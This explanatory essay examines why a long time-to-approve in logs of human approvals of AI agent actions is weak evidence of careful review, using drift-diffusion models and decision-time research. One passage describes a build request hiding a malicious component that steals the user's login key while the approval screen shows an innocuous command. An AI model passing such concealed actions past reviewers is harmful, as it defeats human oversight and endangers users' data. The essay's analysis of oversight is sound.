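# Why long decision times do not reliably indicate careful deliberation

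## Decision time as evidence of careful review

Decision time is the time a person spends weighing a case before settling on a verdict. Psychologists have timed mental work since the 1860s, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders began the practice, because timing gives them some information about processes they cannot observe directly. In experiments, they measure response time, the interval between a question appearing and the answer. Response time includes both decision time and non-decision time, which is the time spent perceiving the question and pressing the key.

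The same measurement now matters in the supervision of AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them run commands, change files or send payments. Many agents need a person's permission before they take certain actions, and the software around them can log the time between the request appearing and the person clicking "approve". This interval is called the time-to-approve. A long time-to-approve does not reliably indicate careful review. Careful review does tend to take time, but so do hard cases, even when the reviewer is careless.

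Anyone relying on a reviewer needs scrutiny, meaning an examination that would have changed the verdict if the case had been bad. Whether time-to-approve indicates scrutiny depends on what else lengthens it, especially case difficulty, which is how weakly the available evidence favours the right answer over the wrong one.

### How an agent asks, and what the log keeps

A language model cannot act on a computer by itself. It emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and what to do with it, such as running a command or overwriting a file. A separate program, the harness, executes the tool call and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and notes that a single session may repeat it hundreds of times. When approval is required, the harness shows the tool call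 to the user and waits for a decision before executing it. In the classification of defences in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this runtime approval is the only kind that stops the agent so that a human can decide. The simplest interface offers "allow" and "deny", while others let the user edit the action first or attach comments.

Coding agents differ in which actions they ask users to approve. Of the six that Zhong and colleagues compared, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before writing to a file inside the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor write without asking. Two companies with equally attentive staff could therefore record different sets of approvals and different decision times simply because they use different software.

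Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is an example of what a log contains. According to Anthropic, once an organisation turns on the export of usage data, Claude Code records each permission decision with a timestamp, the name of the tool, the outcome (accept or reject) and the source of the decision. An optional tracing feature also times intervals including the wait for the permission decision and the execution that follows. That wait is approximately the time-to-approve.

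Many of the "accepts" in such a log involve no person. A saved rule can approve a command, and since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans leave the decision to an automated classifier unless the user chooses otherwise. An auditor can use the source field to exclude many of these before computing an average. Missing content is harder to fix. According to Anthropic's developer guidance, the export includes durations and tool names by default but omits the content that the agent reads and writes. An organisation that keeps the default settings therefore has a precise record of how long its reviewers took, but very little information about what they were looking at.

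### The appeal of the clock

It is easy to see why people reach for the clock anyway. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, urge their fellow economists to collect response times on the ground that any computerised experiment yields them at virtually no cost, and that collecting them does not disturb the participants. Both advantages carry over to approvals. The reviewer fills in no form and no second expert has to repeat the work. The number is also hard to dispute. A reviewer who insists that he read a long script before approving it will have trouble explaining a log entry of two seconds. (The lack of disturbance lasts only as long as reviewers do not know that somebody is grading them on time. After that, waiting is easy.)

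Record-keeping rules also encourage firms to treat decision time as evidence of careful review. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises customers to log human approvals with timestamps and reviewer identities to create an auditable record of oversight for compliance. A firm that also logs when each request appeared can easily calculate how long each approval took.

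At least one proposal for assessing agents formally counts decision time as evidence of careful review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose first author once served as acting head of the US regulator of national banks, sorts agents into tiers of autonomy. In one tier, a person approves every material action. In the next tier up, the agent handles the whole task and turns to a person only when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard. A bank cannot claim the more closely supervised tier just by configuring the software to ask for approval. The approval log must show that the approvals are substantive, with reviewers "taking time over approvals" and sometimes editing or rejecting what the agent proposes. If the log shows reflexive acceptance instead, the agent counts as more autonomous and moves to the higher tier.

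The draft by Hsu and colleagues lists approval latency, or time-to-approve, first among the evidence a bank can use to show that humans control its agents. It also lists edit rates, rejection rates, what the screen displays and the quality of a sample of reviews, and it recommends inserting harmless but wrong proposals among the real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. The case therefore does not rest on time alone, and Hsu and colleagues seem right that a bank should have to demonstrate human control and not merely configure it. But latency is hard to interpret as evidence of that control, because it also depends on the transactions under review. A bank whose agents propose mostly complicated transactions will show longer latencies than one whose agents propose routine ones, even if its reviewers take no more care.

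### Why the approval rate does not settle it

The obvious alternative to decision time is the share of requests that reviewers approve. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic cites it when discussing approval fatigue, people's tendency to stop paying close attention after repeated prompts. By August 2026, the company was reporting 97%.

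A 93% approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is careless. If 93 of every 100 requests are harmless and wanted, a perfect reviewer will approve 93% of them, but so will a reviewer who reads nothing and refuses seven of every 100 at random. We cannot distinguish these two reviewers by their approval rates, and we can learn little about any reviewer from an approval rate without knowing how many of the requests deserved refusal.

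Anthropic acknowledges in its August announcement that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but says that such a high approval rate suggests many users click through by reflex. As evidence of reflex, it notes that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. These users can evidently push back, but a rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted the work done another way, and a plan offers more to disagree with than a command to run the tests. Both posts also argue for letting a classifier replace the prompts, so Anthropic has an interest in concluding that users approve by reflex.

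According to the same announcement, 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, so the rate describes only the prompts that remain. As people gain experience, they can also shift from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Someone who watches the agent and stops it when it goes wrong is supervising it, but an approval log will show little of this.

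For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests and surveyed another 115. They concluded, among other things, that tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. Neither a single approval nor a long run of them, then, shows whether the user considered the request. The time taken to approve seems to distinguish considered approvals from reflexive ones.

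### Slow thinking and slow answers

The idea that a slow answer is a reflective one gets much of its appeal from dual-process theory, a family of theories that distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Daniel Kahneman calls these System 1 and System 2. *Dual-Process Theory of Thought and Inhibitory Control*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, illustrates the distinction with experiments on syllogisms. Participants decided whether to accept conclusions that were believable (all crows have wings) or absurd (all apples are meat products), and that did or did not follow from the premises. Both believability and logic affected what they accepted. According to dual-process theory, fast thinking produces the feeling that a believable conclusion must be right, and slow thinking checks whether it follows.

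Speed does not define the difference between intuitive and deliberate thinking, though some dual-process researchers have inferred that answer A is intuitive and answer B deliberate because people gave A faster. Under the usual definition, stated in *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016), a stimulus triggers Type 1 processing autonomously, while Type 2 processing works through working memory and can override what Type 1 proposes. This definition does not require a slow answer to come from Type 2 processing, or a good answer to be slow. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) timed 391 people on a short test full of tempting wrong answers and found only a weak correlation between response time and accuracy.

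### Reasoning backwards from the clock

Reverse inference is reasoning from a measurement back to the mental process assumed to have caused it. *Using Decision Models to Enhance Investigations of Individual Differences in Cognitive Neuroscience* contrasts it with forward inference, which starts from the process and predicts the behaviour. "Careful review tends to be slow" is a forward inference, while "This review was slow, so it was careful" is a reverse one. The forward inference can be true even when the reverse one is unlikely to be correct, just as most people with malaria have a fever but most people with a fever do not have malaria.

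*When fixing problems kills personal development* describes a cautionary example from brain imaging. Early studies found that a region called the anterior cingulate cortex becomes active when a task involves cognitive conflict, and many researchers then treated activity there as a sign of conflict. Later work showed that physical or mental effort also activates the region, even without conflict. The paper warns against concluding that every reverse inference is invalid. That seems correct, because how strongly a measurement supports a conclusion depends on how often it would occur if the conclusion were false.

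*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) criticizes researchers for calling certain choices intuitive because people made them quickly, without accounting for how easy the options were to tell apart. The drift-diffusion model, the standard mathematical account of a choice between two options, predicts that people decide more slowly when the evidence is weak, even if they are no more cautious.

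A long time-to-approve is open to the same objection. The screen may also lack information the reviewer needs, a problem that is rare in laboratory tasks. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that asks to run an ordinary build command on a project with a malicious component. The build silently reads the user's private login key and changes their shell configuration, but the prompt displays only the innocuous command. A reviewer could think carefully about that command for five minutes and approve it. The effort would be real, but it would not amount to meaningful scrutiny, because nothing on the screen could have changed the verdict.

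### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how much case difficulty alone can affect decision time. A company has logged 1,000 approvals, 700 for easy cases and 300 for hard ones. Reviewers were careful in half of the easy cases and half of the hard ones. An approval counts as slow if it took more than 30 seconds.

| Case and review | Approvals | Share that were slow | Slow approvals |
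|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, careless | 350 | 5% | 17.5 |
| Easy, careful | 350 | 20% | 70 |
| Hard, careless | 150 | 70% | 105 |
| Hard, careful | 150 | 90% | 135 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 327.5 |

Care lengthens review in both easy and hard cases, so careful review does predict a longer decision time. Of the 327.5 slow approvals (the counts are averages), 70 + 135 = 205 were careful, which is 63%, up from 50% among all approvals. Hard cases accounted for 105 + 135 = 240 of the slow approvals, which is 73%, up from 30%. A long decision time is therefore much stronger evidence that the case was hard than that the reviewer was careful.

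Bayes' rule, in its odds form, shows where the difference comes from:

odds of care, given slow = odds of care beforehand × P(slow, given care) / P(slow, given carelessness)

Careful approvals were slow 41% of the time (205 of 500) and careless ones 24.5% of the time (122.5 of 500). A slow decision therefore raises the odds that an approval was careful from even to about 1.7 to 1. It is stronger evidence that the case was hard, because 80% of hard cases were slow and 12.5% of easy ones were, a ratio of 6.4. A quick decision is only weak evidence of carelessness, since 295 of the 672.5 quick approvals (44%) were careful.

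Comparing reviewers by their decision times can be even more misleading. If one reviewer sees only easy cases and is always careful, 20% of her approvals will be slow, compared with 70% for a colleague who sees only hard cases and is always careless. A manager who treats slow approvals as a sign of care will rank the careless reviewer above the careful one.

The example assumes that care is unrelated to difficulty, which is unlikely. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied vary their scrutiny with the importance of the task, its possible consequences, their trust in the agent and the time they have. If reviewers take more care over hard cases, a larger share of slow approvals will be careful. But an auditor who counts on this is assuming that these particular reviewers take more care over hard cases, which the auditor was supposed to establish from the log.

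Knowing the difficulty of each case would help more. In the table, 70 of the 87.5 slow approvals of easy cases were careful (80%), compared with 135 of the 240 slow approvals of hard cases (56%). Taking 30 seconds is therefore fairly good evidence of care when the case is easy but poor evidence when it is hard. If a log records durations but no command text, the auditor has little way to tell which cases were which.

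## How accumulating evidence produces a decision time

Researchers can use the drift-diffusion model to calculate how much a hard case and a cautious reviewer each lengthen a decision. It is a sequential-sampling model, which assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence over time and decides once there is enough. For a choice between two options, such as approving or refusing a request, a few quantities determine how long the decision takes on average and how often it is right.

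### Origins in a statistical test

The model descends from a test that the statisticians Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War. Suppose an inspector has to accept or reject a batch of goods and wants to stop testing as soon as the answer is clear enough. She tests one item at a time, and after each test she works out how many times more probable the result would be if the batch were good than if it were bad. She then multiplies this ratio by the ratios from the earlier tests. She accepts the batch when the product passes an upper limit, rejects it when the product falls below a lower limit, and otherwise tests another item. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues explain in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006) that no procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

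Taking logarithms turns the running product into a running sum, and the test into a random walk between two limits. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, illustrate this with a walk that starts ten equal steps from either limit. If each step has a 60% chance of going towards the right answer, the walk ends correctly 98% of the time and takes 48 steps on average, by the standard formulas for random walks. If weaker evidence lowers that chance to 55%, the walk takes 76 steps on average and ends correctly 88% of the time. Moving the limits in to six steps from the start, still at 55%, reduces the average to 32 steps and the accuracy to 77%.

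As the steps become smaller and more frequent, the walk turns into a continuous diffusion. Psychologists began to apply such models to human choices around 1960, and the version that Roger Ratcliff published in 1978 became standard. *The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026) explains that earlier versions implied that right and wrong answers take equally long, which experimenters rarely observed. Ratcliff solved this problem by letting the strength of the evidence vary from trial to trial.

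In an example from Ratcliff and McKoon, people take 400 milliseconds on easy trials and are wrong 5% of the time, while on hard trials they take 600 milliseconds and are wrong 20% of the time. Within each kind of trial, right and wrong answers are equally fast. But when equal numbers of easy and hard trials are pooled, wrong answers average 560 milliseconds and right ones 491, because most of the errors come from hard trials. The slow answers in the pool are less accurate even though people are equally cautious on both kinds of trial.

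### One decision, step by step

Imagine a reviewer deciding whether an agent may run a script. She first has to notice the request and take in what it is, which is part of non-decision time. Then she starts to weigh the case. In the model she keeps a running total of net evidence, x, which starts at zero. A familiar file name might move x towards "approve", and an unexpected network address might move it towards "refuse". Over a very short interval dt, the total changes by

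dx = v dt + s dW

The first term is steady progress at the drift rate v, the average speed at which evidence builds up for the right answer. The drift rate is low when the case is hard. The second term is a random jolt with mean zero and variance s² dt. The noise s covers everything that makes the evidence fluctuate from moment to moment, so the same reviewer can take different times, or reach different verdicts, on identical cases.

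Two bounds lie at a distance b on either side of the starting point, one for the right answer and one for the wrong one. The reviewer decides when x first reaches either of them. The distance b is her caution, the net evidence she requires before she will commit herself. Finally she moves the mouse and clicks, which adds the rest of the non-decision time. (Ratcliff and McKoon report the full distance between the bounds, which is 2b when the start is in the middle.)

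The unit of evidence is arbitrary. Doubling v, b and s together has no observable effect, so researchers usually fix one of them, and the calculations below set s to 1. Krajbich points out that the drift rate reflects the decision-maker's ability as well as how easy the options are to tell apart. An engineer who wrote the surrounding code will have a higher drift rate on the same script than a colleague who has never seen that code.

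### The two formulas

For a reviewer who starts midway between the bounds, Bogacz and colleagues give simple formulas, which in the present notation are

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vb/s²))

mean decision time = (b/v) · tanh(vb/s²)

In the accuracy formula, 2vb/s² is the log odds that the decision is right. Accuracy therefore depends on the product of drift rate and caution, so a reviewer whose evidence is half as strong can keep the same accuracy by doubling her caution.

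In the formula for time, b/v is distance divided by speed, the time the decision would take without noise. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, corrects for noise sometimes carrying the total to a bound early. It rises from 0 towards 1 as vb/s² grows, so when the evidence is strong, the time is close to b/v. As the drift rate approaches zero, the mean time approaches b²/s² and accuracy falls to 50%, because noise alone then determines which bound is reached.

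Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) tested a simple model like this one, with a starting point midway between the two boundaries and parameters that don't vary between trials. They asked people to judge the direction of moving dots, and varied both the strength of the motion and the instructions about speed. The model fitted accuracy and the mean time of correct responses well. It fitted errors less well, which were slower on average than correct responses, though not for every participant.

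### Two reviewers

The following numbers are invented, and the time units are arbitrary. One reviewer is cautious (b = 2) and the other less so (b = 1). Easy cases have a drift rate of 4 and hard ones a drift rate of 0.5.

| Reviewer and case | b | v | Mean decision time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious, easy case | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 99.97% |
| Cautious, easy case | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | almost 100% |
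| Less cautious, hard case | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Cautious, hard case | 2 | 0.5 | 3.05 | 88% |

Suppose a manager compares the cautious reviewer on an easy case with the less cautious one on a hard case. The less cautious reviewer takes nearly twice as long, 0.92 units against 0.50, and is wrong more than a quarter of the time. If the manager used decision time to measure care, the less cautious reviewer would rank as the more careful of the two.

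Being careful does take longer on the same case. On a hard case, the cautious reviewer takes more than three times as long as her colleague and is right 15 percentage points more often. On an easy case, she takes twice as long but is barely more accurate, because both are nearly always right.

An experiment in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* (2022) shows the same trade-off in people. Its 32 participants judged the direction of moving dots at a constant level of difficulty. They averaged 832 milliseconds and 78.8% correct when the instructions stressed accuracy, compared with 650 milliseconds and 76.2% correct when the instructions stressed speed. Taking 28% more time raised accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points.

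A long enough average decision time is evidence of caution, provided that the model holds and that the interval really consists of weighing. Since tanh(x) is never greater than x when x is positive, the mean decision time can never exceed b²/s². A reviewer with b = 1 therefore cannot average more than 1 unit, however hard her cases are, and a reviewer who averages 3 units must have a caution of at least 1.73. But to use this limit, an auditor would have to know how many seconds make up a unit for that reviewer, which an approval log does not record.

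A single long decision time is much weaker evidence than a long average. Using the variance formula Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016) derive in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, the less cautious reviewer's times on equally hard cases have a standard deviation of 0.74 around their mean of 0.92. Her slower decisions on those cases are also no more accurate than her faster ones. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) prove in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* that accuracy does not depend on decision time as long as the bounds stay constant. A later section covers bounds that change over time and how much caution is best.

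### Looking in the right place

The cautious reviewer could also look for better evidence instead of waiting for more of the same. Suppose the hard case is a script whose safety depends on one configuration file. If she opens the file, the drift rate might rise from 0.5 to 2. With her caution still at 2, she would need 1.00 unit on average instead of 3.05, and her accuracy would rise from 88% to 99.97%. Even if opening the file takes half a unit, she would finish in about half the time.

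If the file were slightly more informative still, with a drift rate of about 2.2, her mean decision time would be 0.92 units, the same as the less cautious reviewer's for the same script without opening any file. But she would err in fewer than one case in 5,000, while the less cautious reviewer would err in more than one in four.

*The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed* (2026) argues that the drift rate, v, measures how fast information moves a person towards the correct response, which can differ from how fast the person takes information in. Someone who gathers a lot of information but is poor at separating the relevant from the irrelevant will have a low drift rate, like a reviewer who scrolls through 400 lines of output when line 12 settles the matter.

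Evidence can also favour the wrong answer. In the malicious build that Zhong and colleagues describe, everything on the screen favours approving a request that the reviewer should refuse, so the drift rate towards the right answer is negative. With v = −0.5, the less cautious reviewer is right 27% of the time and the cautious one 12%, with the same mean times as before (0.92 and 3.05). Extra caution makes the mistake more likely here because the cautious reviewer waits for a larger amount of misleading evidence. Only a different source of evidence, such as the build files, would help her.

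Caution is therefore different from scrutiny, which means examining a case in a way that would have changed the verdict had the case been bad. Raising the threshold b achieves this only when the available evidence favours the right answer. When it does not, the reviewer has to change the drift rate v, which may lengthen or shorten the decision.

### A reviewer inclined to approve

A reviewer who has approved 50 harmless requests in a row may begin the next one already inclined to approve it. The model represents this inclination by moving the starting point towards the "approve" bound, so she needs less evidence to approve than to refuse. Krajbich explains that the starting point is equivalent to the decision-maker's prior, which is what she believed before seeing any evidence.

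Srivastava and colleagues give the error rate for any starting point x₀ between the bounds, which counts as positive when it lies on the side of the right answer:

error rate = (exp(−2vx₀/s²) − exp(−2vb/s²)) / (exp(2vb/s²) − exp(−2vb/s²))

Suppose the less cautious reviewer is again deciding hard cases (b = 1, v = 0.5), but now starts halfway to "approve". When the request is bad, x₀ is −0.5 and she approves it 54% of the time, compared with 27% from a neutral start. Her most serious error doubles, but her mean decision time on bad requests falls only from 0.92 to 0.82 units, so the change would be hard to detect from decision times alone. On good requests she becomes both faster, at 0.59 units, and more accurate, refusing 10% instead of 27%.

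Whether this inclination is a fault depends on how many of the requests are good. If nine in ten of the hard requests are good, the inclined reviewer is right 85% of the time and the neutral one 73%. The inclined reviewer makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are approvals of bad requests, which usually do more harm than needless refusals.

A stronger prior can remove the weighing altogether. On a hard case, the less cautious reviewer reaches a bound when she is 73% sure, if she starts out neutral. If she knows that 93% of such requests are harmless and still requires only 73% certainty, she will approve at once, before reading anything. Reflexive approval can therefore result from an accurate belief about the requests combined with too low a standard for approving them.

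Ratcliff and McKoon found this kind of shift in an experiment with 17 students, who knew that 75% of the dot displays in a block would move in one direction. The students were faster and more accurate on displays that moved in the likely direction. In the fitted model, the starting point had moved about 30% of the way from the middle to the bound for the likelier answer. The students also read the evidence slightly differently, but this accounted for little of the effect.

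### What moves drift rate and what moves caution

In the two-reviewer example, v reflects difficulty and b reflects carefulness. Ratcliff and McKoon tested this division in two further experiments with moving dots. In each display, some dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random, and the students pressed a key to indicate the common direction.

In the experiment on difficulty, 15 students saw displays in which the share of dots moving together ranged from 50% to 5%. As that share fell, accuracy dropped from 94% to 58%, and mean response time rose from about 550 to 660 milliseconds. Ratcliff and McKoon could reproduce these results by changing only the drift rate, which was nearly nine times as high for the easiest displays as for the hardest.

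The pattern of slowing supports their interpretation. Harder displays delayed the slow responses by as much as 300 milliseconds but the fastest ones by less than 40. Lowering the drift rate in the model has this effect, typically shifting the slow end of the distribution about four times as far as the fast end. Widening the bounds delays the fast responses more, so the slow end shifts only about twice as far as the fast end.

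In the experiment on instructions, Ratcliff and McKoon told 14 students to respond as fast as possible in some blocks and as accurately as possible in others. Stressing accuracy lengthened the median response time by 120 to 200 milliseconds and raised accuracy by at most six percentage points. This time, the model's bounds had to be about 40% farther apart in the accuracy blocks to fit the data, while the drift rate for each level of difficulty stayed the same.

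These experiments are good evidence that difficulty mainly affects v and instructions mainly affect b. But Ratcliff and McKoon held most of the other parameters constant when they fitted the model. The close fit shows that the model can account for the data without changes in those parameters, though they may still have changed.

### Where the separation is imperfect

In *Reexamining the Effects of Speed-Accuracy Instructions With a Diffusion-Model-Based Analysis* (2023), Ratcliff and McKoon returned to the question with four large experiments and more than a million responses, and let every parameter vary. Instructions still mostly changed the distance between the bounds. They also changed non-decision time and had small effects on drift rates, but changes in the variability of drift cancelled out the drift-rate effects. When experimenters pushed people very hard to be fast, caution, non-decision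 time and drift rate all fell. Ratcliff and McKoon suggest that people in such a hurry take in less of the stimulus, so the evidence they weigh is poorer.

Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Hare and the Tortoise* that emphasizing speed can change the evidence people use as well as the amount they require. If the same holds for approvals, a reviewer under pressure to clear a queue may lose accuracy both by stopping sooner and by looking at less informative evidence, but her decision times would show only that she had become faster.

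*Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* (2026) reports a clearer separation between caution and drift rate in children. Instructions to be accurate increased the children's caution and non-decision time, and the data favoured the hypothesis that drift rate did not change. The size of the overlap evidently varies with the task and with how strongly the experimenter stresses speed or accuracy.

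Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018) reported the most demanding test in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*. They gave 17 teams of specialists the same 14 data sets, each comparing two conditions of a dot-motion experiment. The conditions could differ in difficulty, instructions about speed, the proportion of left and right displays, several of these or none. The teams had to work out what differed using only the responses, by whatever method they liked.

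The teams generally identified the real differences. Their most common mistake was to report a change in non-decision time, which no manipulation was meant to affect. They also tended to mistake a change in caution for a change in both caution and difficulty. Smith and Lilburn (2020) report in *Vision for the blind* that inferences from the full diffusion model were right 73% of the time, and that the best analysis was right 93% of the time once they disregarded the false reports about non-decision time.

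Smith and Lilburn argue that some of the apparent overlap comes from a poor description of the moving-dot task. People seem to need about 400 milliseconds to form a full impression of the motion, but the standard model assumes that evidence reaches full strength instantly. A model in which the evidence builds up gradually fitted the same data better. Whether or not they are right, these teams could still confuse caution with difficulty, even with accuracy data and controlled conditions. An auditor who has only approval times would find it much harder to tell the two apart.

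### Slower and less tidy decisions

Judging dots takes under a second, while reviewing a script may take minutes. Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the model only for single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, say that much longer decisions probably involve several attempts at deciding. A reviewer who reads a command, opens a file, is still undecided and then searches the documentation has made several such attempts, so the exact times in the table can't be assumed to apply to her. The reasons difficulty and caution lengthen a decision are more general, since they require only that she gathers imperfect evidence until she has enough.

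Some evidence suggests that the division between drift rate (v) and caution (b) extends beyond tasks with dots. In *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow ("good enough") processing* (2025), people listened to sentences and made decisions about them. Implausible sentences lowered drift rate, and instructions to be accurate raised caution. A model in which plausibility affected only drift rate and instructions affected only caution was preferable to one in which both factors affected both parameters.

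In *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)*, Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) applied the model outside the laboratory, to response times from 954 Americans who answered short questions about their moods several times a day for a week, at their own pace. Schneider and colleagues expected people who were at work to have a lower drift rate, because their attention was divided, and to be less cautious, because they were busy. The estimates fitted this expectation. A lower drift rate lengthens response times and less caution shortens them, so response times might hardly change even when both of these causes do.

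Over the week, drift rates rose and caution fell. Both changes make answers faster, so participants sped up partly because of practice and partly because they required less evidence before answering. A reviewer whose approvals get quicker over her first month may be changing in the same two ways, and no one can tell from her times alone how much of the gain comes from skill.

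## Experiments that separate case difficulty from deliberation

People who decide quickly in economic games are more generous than people who decide slowly, according to Rand, Greene and Nowak's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), which reports ten studies. In the main game, each of four anonymous players starts with 40 units of money and chooses how much to pay into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally, so every unit a player pays in returns half a unit to each of the four. A player who cares only about money should pay in nothing, although the group earns most when everyone pays in everything. The quicker players paid in more. Rand and colleagues inferred from this that cooperation is intuitive and that people become selfish when they stop to calculate.

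An auditor who assumes that slow approvals were carefully considered is inferring deliberation from decision time. To test that inference, an experimenter has to know how hard each choice was, and then either vary the difficulty or compare equally hard choices.

### Why the more popular option is faster

Krajbich and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary experiment on whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. The experimenter offers people a series of choices between one ale and one bourbon. If she stocks fine ales and cheap bourbons, people will often choose ale quickly because it is clearly the better option. They will choose bourbon mainly when the two are close in appeal, which takes longer. She will conclude that ale is the intuitive choice, while a colleague who stocks cheap ales and fine bourbons will conclude the opposite.

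Approvals and refusals can differ in speed for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 requests, of which 60 are obviously fine, 20 are fine but hard to judge, 15 are bad but hard to judge, and 5 are obviously bad. If her caution is 1 and the drift rates are 4 for easy cases and 0.5 for hard ones, as in the earlier invented example, her approvals take 0.41 units of time on average and her refusals 0.77. She applied the same caution to every request, so a manager would be wrong to conclude from these times that she approves by reflex and refuses only after thought. If most of the requests were obviously bad, her refusals would be faster than her approvals.

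Krajbich and colleagues looked for this effect in a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. Each of 25 people made 70 choices between two divisions, one better for the chooser and the other better for the stranger. The typical selfish choice took 2.8 seconds and the typical generous one took 3.1. Selfishness would be the intuitive response in this game by the reasoning of Rand and colleagues.

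But these people chose the selfish division 64% of the time, which suggests that they often found it clearly better. The more often a person chose selfishly, the slower their generous choices were compared with their selfish ones (a correlation of 0.6). People who chose each kind about half the time were about equally fast at both.

For a more direct test, Krajbich and colleagues estimated how much each person valued the stranger's money relative to their own. They used this to calculate how strongly the person should prefer one division over the other, with a larger difference in value meaning an easier choice. People took longer when the difference was small. Among choices with similar differences, selfish and generous ones took about the same time. With only 25 people, the study could have missed a small remaining gap, but difficulty is enough to explain the original one.

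The second experiment shows that an analyst can create a gap in decision speed just by selecting trials. Forty-one people each made 216 choices between $25 now and $25 to $54 after a delay of 7 to 200 days. They took the immediate money 53% of the time. Those choices took 1.17 seconds and choices to wait took 1.23, a difference that chance could easily produce. Krajbich and colleagues then kept only 140 of the trials, chosen so that the immediate money would usually look attractive. In this subset, people took the immediate money 68% of the time, and those choices were reliably faster, at 1.15 seconds compared with 1.26. The gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for how much each person discounted delayed money.

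Approval software selects cases in a similar way. When a user writes a rule that lets routine commands run without asking, the easiest approvals no longer appear in the log. The average approval time then rises, even if the user gives each remaining request as much thought as before.

### Reversing the correlation

The third experiment repeated Rand and colleagues' game but varied how much a contribution was worth. In the original, each unit paid in returned 0.5 units to every player. Krajbich and colleagues added a version that returned 0.3, which made giving expensive and not very useful, and one that returned 0.9, which made it cheap and very useful. The analysis covered 175 students, who each played all three versions.

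| Return to each player per unit | Average share contributed | Quicker half contributed | Slower half contributed | Correlation of time with giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% | −0.15 |

The faster half of players gave more than the slower half only when giving was cheap. When it was expensive, they gave much less. In each version, the faster players leaned towards whatever most players found attractive. If generosity were intuitive and speed revealed intuition, they should have given more in every version.

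The evidence for the reversal is uneven. The correlation is strong at 0.3, barely statistically significant at 0.9, and not significant at 0.5. The 0.5 version also did not reproduce the original finding, since the slower students gave slightly more. Krajbich and colleagues point out that players in the original study contributed slightly more than half of their money and the students in Zurich slightly less, so their account predicts opposite directions in the two studies. That explanation is plausible, but it would be hard to confirm because both averages are so close to half.

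None of this shows that people lack generous intuitions, and Krajbich and colleagues are careful to say so.

### Torn people are slow

Rand himself helped revise the original interpretation. Evans, Dillon and Rand's *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (2015) found that people who gave an intermediate amount took longer to decide than both the very selfish and the very cooperative, so response time plotted against giving forms an upside-down U. Generous people will therefore be slower than others in a study where most people range from selfish to middling, and faster in one where most range from middling to generous. This could explain why earlier studies had reported both results.

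Evans and colleagues attribute the slowness to conflict between wanting to keep the money and wanting to help. Making people feel more conflicted led them to respond more slowly and to contribute intermediate amounts more often. In two further studies, encouraging people to rely on intuition increased cooperation but did not change how conflicted they felt or how extreme their decisions were. Reliance on intuition could therefore be changed without changing conflict, which shows that conflict and reflection are separable.

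A reviewer who feels torn can take a long time to decide without checking anything. If a colleague is waiting for a database change that she does not understand, she might hesitate for a minute because she is uncomfortable, then approve it without opening the file.

### What happens when people have to hurry

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by controlling how long people take to decide. If generosity is intuitive, people who have to answer quickly should be more generous than people who have to wait. Rand and colleagues also used this method, and the criticism by Krajbich and colleagues does not cover the results of such experiments.

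In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) had 102 people play 200 small dictator games each. In one game, the chooser could take 95 and leave the other person 18, or take 85 and leave 21. People had to answer within 2 seconds in one block of 50 games, had to wait 10 seconds before answering in another, and could take as long as they liked in the remaining two.

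Time pressure made the generally generous people more generous and the generally selfish people more selfish. Waiting made the selfish people less selfish, but the drop in generosity among the generous people was too small to be conclusive. The average over the whole group could therefore show an effect in either direction, or none, depending on who took part.

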